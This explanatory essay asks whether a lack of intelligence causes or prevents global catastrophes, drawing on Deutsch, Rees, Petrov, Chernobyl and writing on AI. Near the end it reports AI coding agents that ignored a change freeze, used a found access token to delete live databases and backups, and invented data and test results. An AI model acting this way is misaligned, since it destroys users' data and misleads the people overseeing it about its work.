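# Does too little intelligence, human or artificial, cause catastrophes or prevent them?

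## What is meant by intelligence, catastrophe and risk factor

The study of global catastrophic risk deals with events that could do serious harm worldwide, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control. Some writers in the field blame catastrophes on a lack of intelligence, as when people misjudge a crisis or mishandle a virus, or when machines carry out instructions with no grasp of the consequences. Others think a lack of intelligence is part of the reason the worst catastrophes have not happened, since the few people who would like to kill millions are seldom able to, and AI systems have not been capable enough to do it on their own.

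The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, argues that humanity has gained the power to destroy itself while its wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), a New Statesman article written with the astronomer Martin Rees, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that very few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of those few have the "knowledge, skill, intelligence and discipline to engineer a superbug". Ord writes about wisdom and Pinker about a combination of four qualities, so they are not discussing quite the same thing, and much of the apparent contradiction comes from using terms that are too broad.

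### Intelligence, knowledge, control and competence

Intelligence here means how efficiently a person or system finds actions or answers that work, given the same knowledge and resources. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives an exact version. Two systems receive the same task, the same accessible knowledge and the same computing budget. Each hands over $k$ proposals in order of preference, and a test that everyone has agreed on beforehand accepts or rejects each proposal. The score on that task is

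$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{E(h_i)=\text{accept}\}$$

where $h_i$ is the proposal in place $i$, $E$ is the test, the term in bold counts 1 for an accepted proposal and 0 for a rejected one, the weights $w_i$ never increase down the list, and $W$ is their sum. Whichever system has the higher average score over many tasks in a domain is the more intelligent one in that domain. With three proposals and weights of 3, 2 and 1, a system scores 3/6 if only its first proposal passes and 1/6 if only its last one does.

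Luuk cites two rival definitions, one of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many environments and the other as efficiency in learning new skills. His own has the advantage of separating cleverness from information, which the present question requires. It also makes intelligence relative to a task, so "too little intelligence" has no meaning until someone names the task. It leaves out aims, so a very intelligent person may want terrible things. Rees (2006) makes this point about scientists in *Dark Material*, noting that technical education does not guarantee a balanced mind and can easily coexist with fanaticism.

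Knowledge is the facts and know-how that a person or system can already draw on. Control is the set of actions they are able and permitted to take in the world. Luuk separates the two by asking what a system can read under its present permissions. A document it can open counts as knowledge, but one behind a password it would have to steal does not, because the theft would first increase its control. The result of an experiment that nobody has run doesn't count either. Competence is the ability to bring about a given result, and it requires some mix of intelligence, knowledge and control.

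Intelligence is different from knowledge and from access. If the heating fails in a block of flats, a clever tenant who has never looked inside a boiler will make better guesses than most people would in her place, but she may still be guessing at nightfall. A heating engineer of average intelligence who has repaired the same model fifty times goes straight to the faulty valve, because he remembers the fault and hardly needs to work anything out. However, the boiler is in a locked room, and neither of them can repair it until the caretaker arrives with the key. The caretaker's small son, who understands none of this, can follow his father in, lean on a switch and cut off the hot water for forty families.

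So knowledge can substitute for intelligence, neither is much use without control, and someone with control can do damage with very little of either. Luuk bases a formal model of what AI systems can bring about on these same relations. When someone blames a disaster or a failed plot on stupidity, the people involved may instead have lacked knowledge or control.

### Catastrophes and risk factors

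A catastrophe is an event that does serious harm on a global scale. The boundary is not sharp, so people who need one have to pick a number. For a bet about biological disasters, Rees and Pinker chose one million casualties from a single event within six months. Rees thinks a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union could have killed a billion people.

A catastrophe is existential if it ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, for example through a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a dystopia from which it never escapes. Ord defines an existential risk as "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm ..." (quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *What is existential security*). A war that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but it would be existential only if the survivors could never rebuild.

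Rees's conference paper *Existential Risks* makes much the same distinction. He writes that most of the events that worry him would be grave setbacks that left many people alive. He turns to physics for threats to everything at once. Before the first atomic bomb test, Hans Bethe and two colleagues calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and satisfied themselves that the safety margin was large. The difference in scale affects what counts as evidence. A group that could cause a million casualties might still be nowhere near able to end humanity, and a record of failed attacks on cities is weak evidence of how hard that larger task would be.

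A risk factor is a condition that raises the probability of a catastrophe without being a catastrophe itself. The idea comes from public health. Smoking is not a disease, but it makes several diseases likelier, and researchers can ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked. War between great powers plays a similar part in Ord's thinking about existential risk. In symbols, a condition $F$ is a risk factor for a catastrophe $C$ if

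$$P(C \mid F) > P(C \mid \text{not } F)$$

with everything else held equal. The last proviso matters, because a condition that merely tends to accompany catastrophes would otherwise pass the test.

The inequality must also refer to a specific kind of catastrophe, because the same condition can make one kind more likely and another less likely. Secrecy in virus research may be an example. It keeps dangerous methods from people who would misuse them, but it also keeps outside scientists from noticing that a laboratory is careless. A lack of intelligence could likewise raise the risk of some catastrophes and lower the risk of others.

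### Three claims

The cause claim is that too little intelligence causes catastrophes. The limit claim is that too little intelligence prevents the worst catastrophes. The narrowing claim is that the gaps in capability that the limit claim depends on are closing quickly.

Someone could hold all three claims. Someone who holds the narrowing claim can agree with the limit claim that incompetence has protected the world so far, but deny that the protection will last. Supporting the cause claim requires examples of disasters, or near-disasters, that more intelligent people or machines would have avoided. Supporting the limit claim requires examples of people who tried to do great harm and failed because they lacked the ability, or of AI systems that fall short in the same way. The narrowing claim is about a rate of change, so supporting it requires measurements at more than one date.

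### Error and terror

Rees, a cosmologist and former Astronomer Royal of Britain, has warned since 2002 about small groups with powerful technology. In *Dark Material* he told his audience that even a single person would become able to cause massive disruption "through error or terror". Terror here means intended harm, and error means unintended harm of the same size. Rees's "terror" is broader than terrorism. The person who frightens him most is a loner trained in biology who has no political programme but thinks there are too many people on the planet. His "error" is also broad, covering both a virus that leaks from a laboratory and the risk of nuclear war during the Cold War. The superpowers could have stumbled into that war "through muddle or miscalculation", he writes in an essay for the online magazine Edge.

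The distinction concerns only intention, and the damage can be identical. Rees bet that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning no later than the end of 2020. Matt Ridley, a science writer who knows both men, quotes Rees's explanation at the time that a bioerror has the same effect as a terror attack but is inadvertent. Pinker took the other side in 2017, for $400. Covid-19 killed far more than a million people, but the outcome of the bet depended on where the virus had come from, because an accident at the Wuhan Institute of Virology would count and a natural pandemic would not. In 2022 the two agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of eleven had judged a laboratory leak more likely than not. Ridley, who believed in the leak, expected the agencies to keep silent and Pinker to win. Pinker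 also expected to win, though he put the probability of a leak at 0.6. Nobody in this argument proposed that an attacker had released the virus, so if the disaster was man-made, it was a bioerror.

Separating accidental catastrophes from deliberate ones removes most of the contradiction between the cause claim and the limit claim. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thousand people work with a dangerous technology, and that 999 of them mean well and one wants to use it to kill. If each well-meaning worker has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster by accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident is about 1 per cent. If the would-be killer is inept, his chance of success may be 0.1 per cent. If all thousand people were more intelligent and nothing else changed, the well-meaning workers would foresee more of what could go wrong. Each one's chance of causing an accident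 might fall to 1 in 1,000,000, and the total chance to about 0.1 per cent. But the killer would also overcome more obstacles, and his chance of success might rise to 2 per cent. The lack of intelligence had therefore made accidents more likely and a successful attack less likely. Whether greater intelligence raises or lowers the total risk depends on how much each of the two risks changes.

But highly intelligent people also have accidents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, gives the example of the Mariner 1 spacecraft, which crashed because of one missing hyphen. Another check of the code would presumably have helped the engineers more than greater intelligence. Plots also fail for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. Rees and Pinker list mishaps, incompetence, defection and surveillance, and even a brilliant conspirator can have an accomplice who goes to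 the police.

A large accident also requires a good deal of competence beforehand. In 2011, two research groups, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, showed that scientists could make the H5N1 influenza virus more virulent and more transmissible. People can leak such a virus only if they can first make or obtain it. Up to a point, then, a lack of ability protects against accidents as well as deliberate attacks. The claim that too little intelligence causes catastrophes is most plausible where people already control something powerful that they do not understand well enough.

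### Language models and agents

Much of the recent argument concerns AI, and two kinds of system come up often. One is the large language model, a program that continues text. Its developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and tune those numbers on an enormous body of writing until the network predicts the next word fragment well. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. To reply, the model produces one fragment, adds it to the text so far and repeats the step.

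An AI agent is a model that software connects to tools and runs in a loop. The model selects an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is done, often without a person checking each step. Luuk describes agents that call tools, browse the web and execute code on their own. An agent gets much of its knowledge from training and its control from its tools and permissions. A company that gives an agent a password can therefore make it more competent in an afternoon without making it more intelligent.

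Error and terror both have counterparts in AI safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls a harmful output a mistake if the system did not know that it would lead to harm the developer did not intend, and calls it misuse if the user wants the harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also recognises misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. Misalignment does not clearly fit either of Rees's words. It resembles error because no human meant any harm, but extra intelligence would help a misaligned system as it helps an attacker, so for the limit claim it belongs with terror.

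Intention is also separate from success. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies AI risks by intention and, separately, by competence, meaning whether a model succeeds at something people do not want or fails at something they do want. One system can do both. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) gives the example of a system that reasons and plans very well but understands side effects poorly and does not keep to safety guidelines, so it competently carries out an unsafe plan. The system might not have carried out the plan if it had been worse at planning or had understood the consequences better.

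## The view that catastrophes come from too little human understanding

The claim that too little understanding causes catastrophes is much older than AI. Its best-known version comes from *The Outline of History*, a popular history of the world that the novelist H. G. Wells published just after the First World War. Wells wrote that human history "becomes more and more a race between education and catastrophe".

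Wells thought that war would end human society unless people ended war first. Over ten thousand years, political units had grown from the family tribe to the modern state, and weapons had grown with them. He thought that ending war required a world government. The obstacles were national loyalty, racial prejudice and suspicion of foreigners, which he believed came from upbringing and could be removed by better education. In a catalogue note, the University of Illinois Library sums up his view: if everyone learned about humanity's common origin, nationhood would look like a fiction and war would end.

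Wells also expected universal education to find more clever people, since England alone must have produced "scores of Newtons who never learnt to read". But by education he meant much more than information, and at its core he put religious training, in the broad sense of devotion to other people. He admitted that nobody could measure how much people had to learn or how long it would take, so we can't tell whether education or catastrophe is ahead in his race. A sceptic can point to Germany, which in 1933 had near-universal literacy and some of the best universities in the world. Wells could consistently answer that German schools had taught the wrong things, because he already blamed nationalism on teaching. But that answer would also mean that people's loyalties matter more than how much they understand.

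The Canadian political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon described the race more exactly in *The Ingenuity Gap* (2000). He defines ingenuity as ideas that people can apply to practical problems, whether technical, such as how to irrigate a dry field, or social, such as how to run a court that farmers trust. An ingenuity gap opens when a society's need for these ideas grows faster than its supply. The need grows as societies become larger, faster and more tightly connected, because their problems then have more parts and must be solved sooner. The supply can grow too, but markets pay too little for ideas that benefit everybody, research is slow, and powerful groups block reforms that would cost them money.

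The shortage of ingenuity is therefore relative to need. Suppose, with invented growth rates, that a society's need for ingenuity grows by 3 per cent a year and its supply by 2 per cent, starting from the same level. After fifty years, supply has grown to about 2.7 times its original level and need to about 4.4 times, so the society lacks more than a third of the ingenuity it needs. Ignorance can become a greater danger even as people learn more, contrary to a common objection. The argument's weakness is that the gap is hard to measure. Ingenuity has no unit, and people usually notice a gap after something has failed, when almost any failure can look like the result of one.

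### Good's machine and his change of mind

If people cannot supply enough good thinking, machines might. Good (1966) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine," meaning a machine that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

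Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, interprets the opening sentence as a response to the Cold War. Good had seen computers help to defeat Germany, and he faced a nuclear arms race, pollution and further wars that people did not seem able to think their way out of. In 1998, however, Good wrote in a short biographical note for an award ceremony that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that people were behaving like lemmings.

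Good only says that he suspects this, and he gives his reason in one sentence. He thought that countries would race each other towards the danger, not that people would fail to see it or that the machines would be too stupid to help. He had first blamed the human predicament on a lack of intelligence, but he came to blame it largely on incentives.

Good's earlier opinion still has supporters. In *The World Needs More Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng argues that progress over many centuries has come largely from people getting smarter and better educated, and that AI can now make intelligence cheap. Others would raise human intelligence directly, through drugs or genetics. Ng defines intelligence as the ability to apply skills and knowledge to make good decisions. If "good" means wise or kind, more intelligence is an improvement by definition. If it only means effective, a skilled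 poisoner also makes good decisions. Ng accepts that people can use intelligence for evil purposes, so he seems to mean effective, in which case his conclusion depends on how many people use intelligence well.

### Deutsch's principle

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing, makes the most ambitious version of the claim that too little understanding causes catastrophes. In the chapter on optimism in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he maintains that "all evils are caused by insufficient knowledge". When people try to improve something and fail, he writes, it is "always because we did not know enough, in time". He calls this theory of why things go wrong optimism, though it doesn't predict that people will succeed.

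Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, a podcast interview with Deutsch, summarised the reasoning, and Deutsch accepted the summary. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Take any change to the physical world that someone might want, such as the end of a disease. The laws of nature either forbid it or they don't.
2. Suppose they don't forbid it, but nobody could ever bring it about, whatever they knew.
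3. That impossibility would be a regularity in nature, and science could explain it only by a law. So a law of nature would forbid the change after all, which contradicts step 2.
4. Therefore people can achieve anything that the laws of nature allow, given the right knowledge.

No law of nature requires wars or epidemics. Deutsch concludes that people still suffer from them because they do not yet know how to get rid of them.

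Harris suspected that the argument relied on a trick of definition. He imagined two surgeons on an island with a friend who has appendicitis. They know everything about removing an appendix, but they have no instruments, and everything on the island is as soft as cheese. Deutsch agreed that there might be no knowledge that could save the friend on the island. He said the laws of physics limit what people can do in a particular place at a particular time, just as they prevent anyone from reaching the nearest star within a year.

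This reply protects the argument but makes the conclusion less useful, because anyone facing a catastrophe is in a particular place with limited time. In the comments on the blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2022) makes a similar complaint about Deutsch's claim that human minds can in principle understand anything. He points out that this ability would not stop him from losing at chess to Magnus Carlsen. Given long enough, he could learn everything Carlsen knows, but the game would be over by then. Much of the meaning of Deutsch's sentence therefore depends on the words "in time".

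The claim about evils also does not follow from step 4. In step 4, enough knowledge would remove an evil, but that does not show that a lack of knowledge caused it. Enough water would put out any house fire, but a fire investigator who finds a faulty heater does not report a lack of water as the cause.

Deutsch also uses the word "knowledge" more broadly than this report does. He means any information that is true and useful and tends to preserve itself, so genes contain knowledge, and so do books that nobody is reading. He told Harris that IQ is "just knowledge of a certain type", so his principle covers both what people know and how well they think. Harris asked him to imagine that a plague in 1850 had killed everyone with an IQ above 100 and that all the survivors' descendants had IQs of 100. Harris suggested that nobody would then have invented the computer. Deutsch disagreed, because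 he thinks culture decides whether people use their minds. For most of human existence, people were able to do science but did not, because their cultures discouraged criticism. He fears that people in the West do not understand what keeps their civilisation stable, and he compares them to passengers in a submarine who think it is a motorboat and want to open the hatches for a better view.

So Deutsch supports the claim that too little intelligence causes catastrophes, but mainly as a claim about knowledge and culture. He does not think humanity's problem is a shortage of raw brainpower.

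### A false alarm in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Tension was already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the bunker near Moscow that received the satellite data, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He was right, and investigators later blamed sunlight reflected off high clouds into the satellites' sensors.

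Petrov explained his decision in later interviews. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and the ground radars had detected nothing. He also said he had been far from certain. Some specialists doubt that a different report from him would have led to war, since Soviet commanders would probably have waited for the radars to confirm it.

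Petrov's good judgement seems to have helped. He believed that other officers, who had purely military training, would have reported the alarm as genuine. But it is hard to credit his decision to intelligence alone. He was an engineer who had worked on the system's instructions, and much of his reasoning relied on what he knew about its defects. A cleverer officer who didn't know about them might have trusted the computer.

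More information would have shown that the alarm was false. A second satellite watching from another angle would not have seen the same reflection, and the radars would have shown within minutes that no missiles were coming. But those minutes would still have been dangerous, because each superpower feared that the other might destroy its missiles on the ground and so had a motive to launch quickly. If both had been confident that their forces would survive a first strike, they could have waited until morning to respond to an alarm. The Soviet authorities did not encourage good judgement either, since they reprimanded Petrov for failing to fill in the log during the alarm.

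### The explosion at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, the night shift at reactor 4 of the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine ran a safety test to find out whether a turbine slowing down after losing its steam could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. An electricity controller in Kiev had asked the plant to keep generating through the previous evening, so a shift that had hardly prepared for the test had to run it. The reactor's power dropped far below the planned level. To raise it, the operators withdrew most of the control rods, which absorb neutrons and so slow the nuclear reaction.

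The design of the reactor made this extremely dangerous. When its cooling water turned to steam, the power rose, which boiled more water. The control rods were also flawed. Each had a length of graphite, which helps the reaction along, below its absorbing part. When a fully withdrawn rod started to move back in, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and water absorbs neutrons better than graphite does. An emergency shutdown could therefore increase the power there for the first few seconds. An operator pressed the shutdown button, and within seconds the reactor was out of control. It exploded soon afterwards.

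Engineers had noticed the fault in the rods in 1983, when they started up a reactor of the same type at Ignalina in Lithuania. The design organisation wrote to the other plants to say it would limit how far operators could withdraw the rods, but it never did. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, whose experts advise the International Atomic Energy Agency, described this history in a 1992 report, which found a widespread belief that the conditions in which the fault mattered would never occur.

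More intelligent operators might have prevented the explosion by abandoning the test when the power fell so low, but operators of ordinary intelligence would also have abandoned it if they had followed the written programme. Even a brilliant operator could hardly have guessed that the shutdown button would briefly raise the reactor's power. A single page of clear information would probably have made more difference than greater intelligence.

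Information about the reactor's fault existed before the Chernobyl accident but had little effect, partly because the designers had little to gain from publicising a fault in a reactor that the Soviet state was proud of. Secrecy also kept the operators from learning about earlier accidents at similar plants. The staff at Chernobyl had failed to complete the same test in previous years and wanted to finish it. When the Soviet government reported on the disaster in 1986, it put most of the blame on the operators. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group largely accepted this until it revised its judgement in 1992.

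The claim that catastrophes come from too little human understanding fits Chernobyl if it means that the operators understood too little, but much less well if it means that nobody in the Soviet nuclear industry understood enough.

### When people know what to do

This is close to Martin Rees's reply to Deutsch. Deutsch and Rees (2015), in *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment*, debated whether all problems stem from a lack of knowledge. Rees in effect described himself as an optimist about technology and a pessimist about politics. He reasons that present knowledge is already enough to achieve a sustainable world this century and that the obstacles are "intractable politics and sociology", according to a description of another of his talks by the RSA, a London society that holds public lectures.

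Deutsch and Rees differ over what happens after someone has found a solution. Deutsch told Harris that creating knowledge takes effort but applying it is automatic. Once invented, clothes kept people warm without further thought, and water now reaches the tap without anyone carrying it. Those solutions benefit whoever adopts them, but the letter about the control rods asked people to accept restrictions and costs to guard against an accident they did not expect, and it achieved nothing.

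A simple model shows how knowledge can fail to prevent a bad outcome even when everyone has it. Two rival countries can each build a dangerous weapon or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points, and if both build it, each gets 2. A country that builds it alone gets 4 points and leaves its rival with 1. Whatever the other country does, building the weapon is worth one point more than holding back, so both countries build it and get 2 points each instead of the 3 they would have got by both holding back. Both governments may be brilliant and know all these figures, but more intelligence will not help them while the figures stay the same.

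A treaty with inspectors could add a penalty of 2 points for building the weapon. Building it would then be worth 2 points if the rival holds back, less than the 3 for also holding back, and nothing if the rival builds, less than the 1 for holding back. Both countries therefore hold back. The treaty changes their incentives without changing how intelligent their governments are. Good came to fear this kind of competition.

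Deutsch can reasonably answer that somebody had to think of the treaty and work out how to inspect weapons sites, and that this is knowledge. Homer-Dixon would call it social ingenuity. On this view, Rees has only described an unsolved political problem. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Horgan asked whether the world could end war, and Deutsch replied that it could, since war is an evil and all evils are due to a lack of knowledge. But putting a workable treaty into force also takes someone with the power and will to punish cheats, and a government that profits from the arms race may understand the treaty perfectly and still refuse to sign.

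Quillette's *The Unconstrained Vision of David Deutsch* (2019) connects Deutsch's optimism with a distinction made by the economist Thomas Sowell. People with an unconstrained vision think reason can improve human beings and their institutions without any fixed limit. People with a constrained vision take selfishness as given and try to arrange incentives so that it does less damage. Petrov's false alarm and Chernobyl suggest that both views are partly right, because in each case better information would have helped and people's incentives made the mistake more dangerous.

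### Whether morality is knowledge

Some people want to do harm and know exactly what they are doing. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* raises the obvious objection that blaming Hitler, Stalin and Mao on insufficient knowledge sounds absurd. A smaller case is easier to analyse. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 of his patients, mostly with injections of a strong painkiller. He did not lack medical knowledge, and more of it would only have made him harder to catch.

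One defence of Deutsch's principle is that the authorities could have stopped Shipman years earlier if they had known how to spot a suspicious pattern of death certificates. That is true, but someone with the right knowledge could have prevented nearly any crime. The authorities' lack of knowledge doesn't explain why Shipman killed people.

Deutsch defends this view by arguing that morality is a form of knowledge. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation about AI arranged by the podcaster Joseph Walker, Pinker followed David Hume in treating goals as independent of intelligence. A thermostat has a goal, and making it cleverer would not change that goal. Deutsch answered that a thermostat is not creative. A creative mind has to choose between conflicting aims, so it must be able to revise its values or it will eventually get stuck. He had already told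 Harris that people correct their moral ideas much as scientists correct their theories. People are born afraid of heights, for example, and some learn to enjoy parachuting.

This is an old and serious view. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates argues that nobody does wrong willingly. The view also fits some of history, since people who once defended slavery came to regard it as a mistake. If argument can improve moral ideas, it makes sense to say that some people know more about right and wrong than others, and Hitler can count as someone who was terribly mistaken about morality.

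Deutsch's principle is hard to test because it is unclear how anyone could tell that a person has moral knowledge. If the only sign of it is good behaviour, then everyone who does evil lacks it by definition, and no case could count against the principle. The principle can be tested only if moral knowledge has some other sign, such as being able to explain why an act is wrong, answer objections and sincerely agree with the conclusion. But by that standard, counterexamples are common. A man may know that he should not drive home drunk, say so at the start of the evening, and do it anyway.

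So the principle survives if "knowledge" includes moral knowledge, but only because nothing could then refute it. Deutsch might not object, since he told Harris that philosophical theories, unlike scientific ones, cannot be tested by experiment, and that people should judge any theory by how well its explanation stands up to criticism. But the broad principle still explains particular catastrophes badly by that standard, because it gives the same explanation for Petrov's false alarm, the explosion at Chernobyl and Shipman's murders, although they needed different remedies.

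It also puts moral and technical knowledge under one name, though they can have opposite effects. Deutsch told Horgan that he worried most about weapons of mass destruction in the hands of people with evil ideologies. On his theory, those people lack moral knowledge. More technical knowledge would make them more dangerous. He seems aware of this, because he told Harris that people might need to misuse knowledge only once to end the human project. In a conversation with Walker, he estimated that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society, which would be about 80 people in a world of eight billion. He added that nobody has yet worked out how to spread Enlightenment values to bad actors, and that humanity is doomed unless someone eventually does. He thinks that Western countries' nuclear weapons have given us decades in which to try. But such weapons cost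 a much smaller share of a country's wealth than they did in 1944, and he expects them to become cheaper still.

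## The view that machines are dangerous because they are not intelligent enough

Several writers think the main danger from AI comes from giving machines more control than their limited understanding warrants. They think people are distracted from this danger by the usual fear of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. The Soviet computer that alarmed Stanislav Petrov in 1983 made the kind of error they have in mind. It worked as designed, but its designers had not foreseen the reflected sunlight that caused its false report. The error did no harm because the computer could only raise an alarm, and people decided how to respond.

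The computer scientist Mark Bishop wrote *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* in reply to Stephen Hawking's warning that AI would redesign itself faster and faster until it superseded humanity. Bishop thinks machines will never match the whole human mind, for three reasons. First, he thinks computers understand nothing, like the person in the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment who knows no Chinese but gives sensible answers to questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Second, he argues that if a program could make a robot conscious, consciousness would have to exist everywhere, even in a cup of tea. Third, he accepts Roger Penrose's argument that mathematicians see some truths through an insight that no program can have.

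All three arguments are controversial, and they do little to show that machines are dangerous. A weapon can hit its target without being conscious. Penrose's argument might at least imply a limit on what machines can do, but The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes AI systems that have beaten people at advanced mathematics and still sometimes fail at problems for schoolchildren.

Bishop's practical worry is more persuasive. He fears that badly designed autonomous weapons, facing each other with no person in between, could quickly turn a tense situation into a catastrophe. Two booksellers' pricing programs escalated in a similar way on Amazon in 2011. One set the price of a book about flies at 0.9983 times its rival's price, and the other set its own at about 1.27 times the first one's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and the book's price passed $23 million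 before anyone stepped in. Both programs followed their rules correctly. Two armed drones with equally simple rules for responding to each other might start a battle before an officer had time to intervene.

### Machines without judgement

The literary scholar Michael Falk (2020), in *Artificial Stupidity*, uses a distinction from Immanuel Kant to explain more exactly what such machines lack. People who lack understanding do not have the concepts a situation requires, but they can learn them. People who lack judgement have the concepts but misapply them. Learning more concepts does not cure this, and it gives them more concepts to misapply.

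Falk's example is GoogLeNet, an image-recognition program that won a major competition in 2014. Given 150,000 new photographs, it included the right label among its five best guesses about 93 per cent of the time. But it had only 1,000 labels, none of which meant "something else", so it would have picked one of them even for an X-ray of a broken wrist. Researchers fooled programs of this type by rotating an object, pasting it into an odd scene or changing a few pixels. Falk complains that the program "has no idea how narrow its intelligence is" and so gives absurd answers with confidence.

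If intelligence means efficiency at finding answers that work, it includes judgement, and GoogLeNet had a lot of knowledge but little intelligence. The example is also old, and today's language models can describe an X-ray and express doubt. But they have the same confident tone. Steven Pinker told the Harvard Gazette (2023) that ChatGPT had listed four female presidents of the United States, including Luci Baines Johnson, a president's daughter.

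Falk is equally interested in the people who rely on such machines. In Edmund Spenser's poem *The Faerie Queene*, the knight Artegall has an iron servant, Talus, who punishes lawbreakers and always obeys. Artegall gets used to sending Talus to do things he would rather not do himself. When they land on an island, Artegall still has to stop Talus from killing everyone there. But he ends up ruling the island, which is too large for him to oversee, and lets Talus act there unsupervised. A poem is not evidence about how people behave, but this one describes a plausible danger, which is that a machine's obedience makes the effort of supervising it seem unnecessary.

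*Artificial Intelligence and Human Stupidity*, a lesson by Bergstrom and West from an online course about language models, gives real examples. A New York City chatbot told landlords how to defraud their tenants. Doctors' offices created millions of medical records with a transcription system that invents text, although its developer had warned against using it in high-risk settings. A Stanford expert on AI used ChatGPT to write sworn testimony about the risks of AI, and the judge found that the testimony cited nonexistent sources.

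Bergstrom and West think people overestimate these systems, like the motorist in an old joke who calls a checkers-playing dog a genius. The farmer points out that the dog loses two games out of three. This comparison will become less apt as AI improves. Bergstrom and West also mention companies that replace staff with AI to save money and do not care whether it works. Those companies may understand the system's faults well but ignore them because the faults harm other people, so more intelligent managers would not necessarily behave better.

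### The agent that deleted a database

The accounts of Bishop, Falk, and Bergstrom and West fit together into a single sequence:

1. People give a system control over something that it does not understand well enough.
2. The system meets a case that its training did not prepare it for.
3. It treats the case as a familiar one and acts wrongly.
4. People go on trusting it after they have had reason to stop.

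A well-documented example comes from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs from instructions in ordinary English. This is called vibe coding, and it lets people make software even if they can't read the code and so can't check it.

Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had instructed it to freeze all changes, but it still had the ability to change the data. When he asked what had happened, it replied that it had panicked after some database queries came back empty. This reply is weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without any reliable record of its reasons. The empty results may have been the unfamiliar case, but nobody has shown this.

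It is clearer that Lemkin trusted the agent for too long. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that in three and a half days he ran up $607.70 in charges on top of his subscription and called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. He then caught the agent inventing data and test results. According to Tom's Hardware, he still seemed positive about it at the end of his eighth day, and he discovered the deletion on the ninth. The agent told him he could not get the data back, and he believed it. The Stack found that Replit's introductory guide said users could undo database changes, and this worked when Lemkin tried it. He went back to using the agent, and on 20 July it broke another freeze within seconds.

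Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, make changes easier to undo, and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. These measures limit the damage the agent can do or make it easier to repair, but they don't make the agent more intelligent.

The same kind of accident happened again with a much more capable model. On 24 April 2026, an agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*). The agent had encountered mismatched login credentials during a routine task. It found an access token elsewhere in the system and used it to run the deletion command (The Indian Express, *‘No warning, no confirmation’*). It assumed the command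 would affect only a test environment (Jacobs, *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*). The hosting company's software didn't ask for confirmation, and it kept the backups on the same storage volume as the data.

Reports differ about the damage. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* states that PocketOS recovered its data two days later, while Jacobs describes staff restoring a three-month-old backup and rebuilding later bookings from payment records and emails. Antipov's July 2026 Russian news report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, described another case, in which the newer Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and backups saved only part of the data.

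These cases prove that better models can still make this mistake, but they don't show how often. Far more people were using agents in 2026 than in 2025, so the number of accidents could have risen even if a model had become much safer per task. Greater intelligence was also not the only remedy. In an international statement of priorities for AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. One principle they recommend is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. PocketOS would have kept its data if the token had not allowed deletion.

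Losing a company's bookings is also very far from a global catastrophe. The same sequence could cause one only if the system controlled something like nuclear weapons, or if many copies of it made the same mistake at about the same time.

### The "hot mess" theory

Copies of a system are more likely to make the same mistake if the system's errors are consistent. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, which holds that as minds become more intelligent, their behaviour becomes less coherent and harder to explain by any single goal. If this is true of AI, an advanced system that goes wrong will more often act erratically than pursue a harmful goal consistently.

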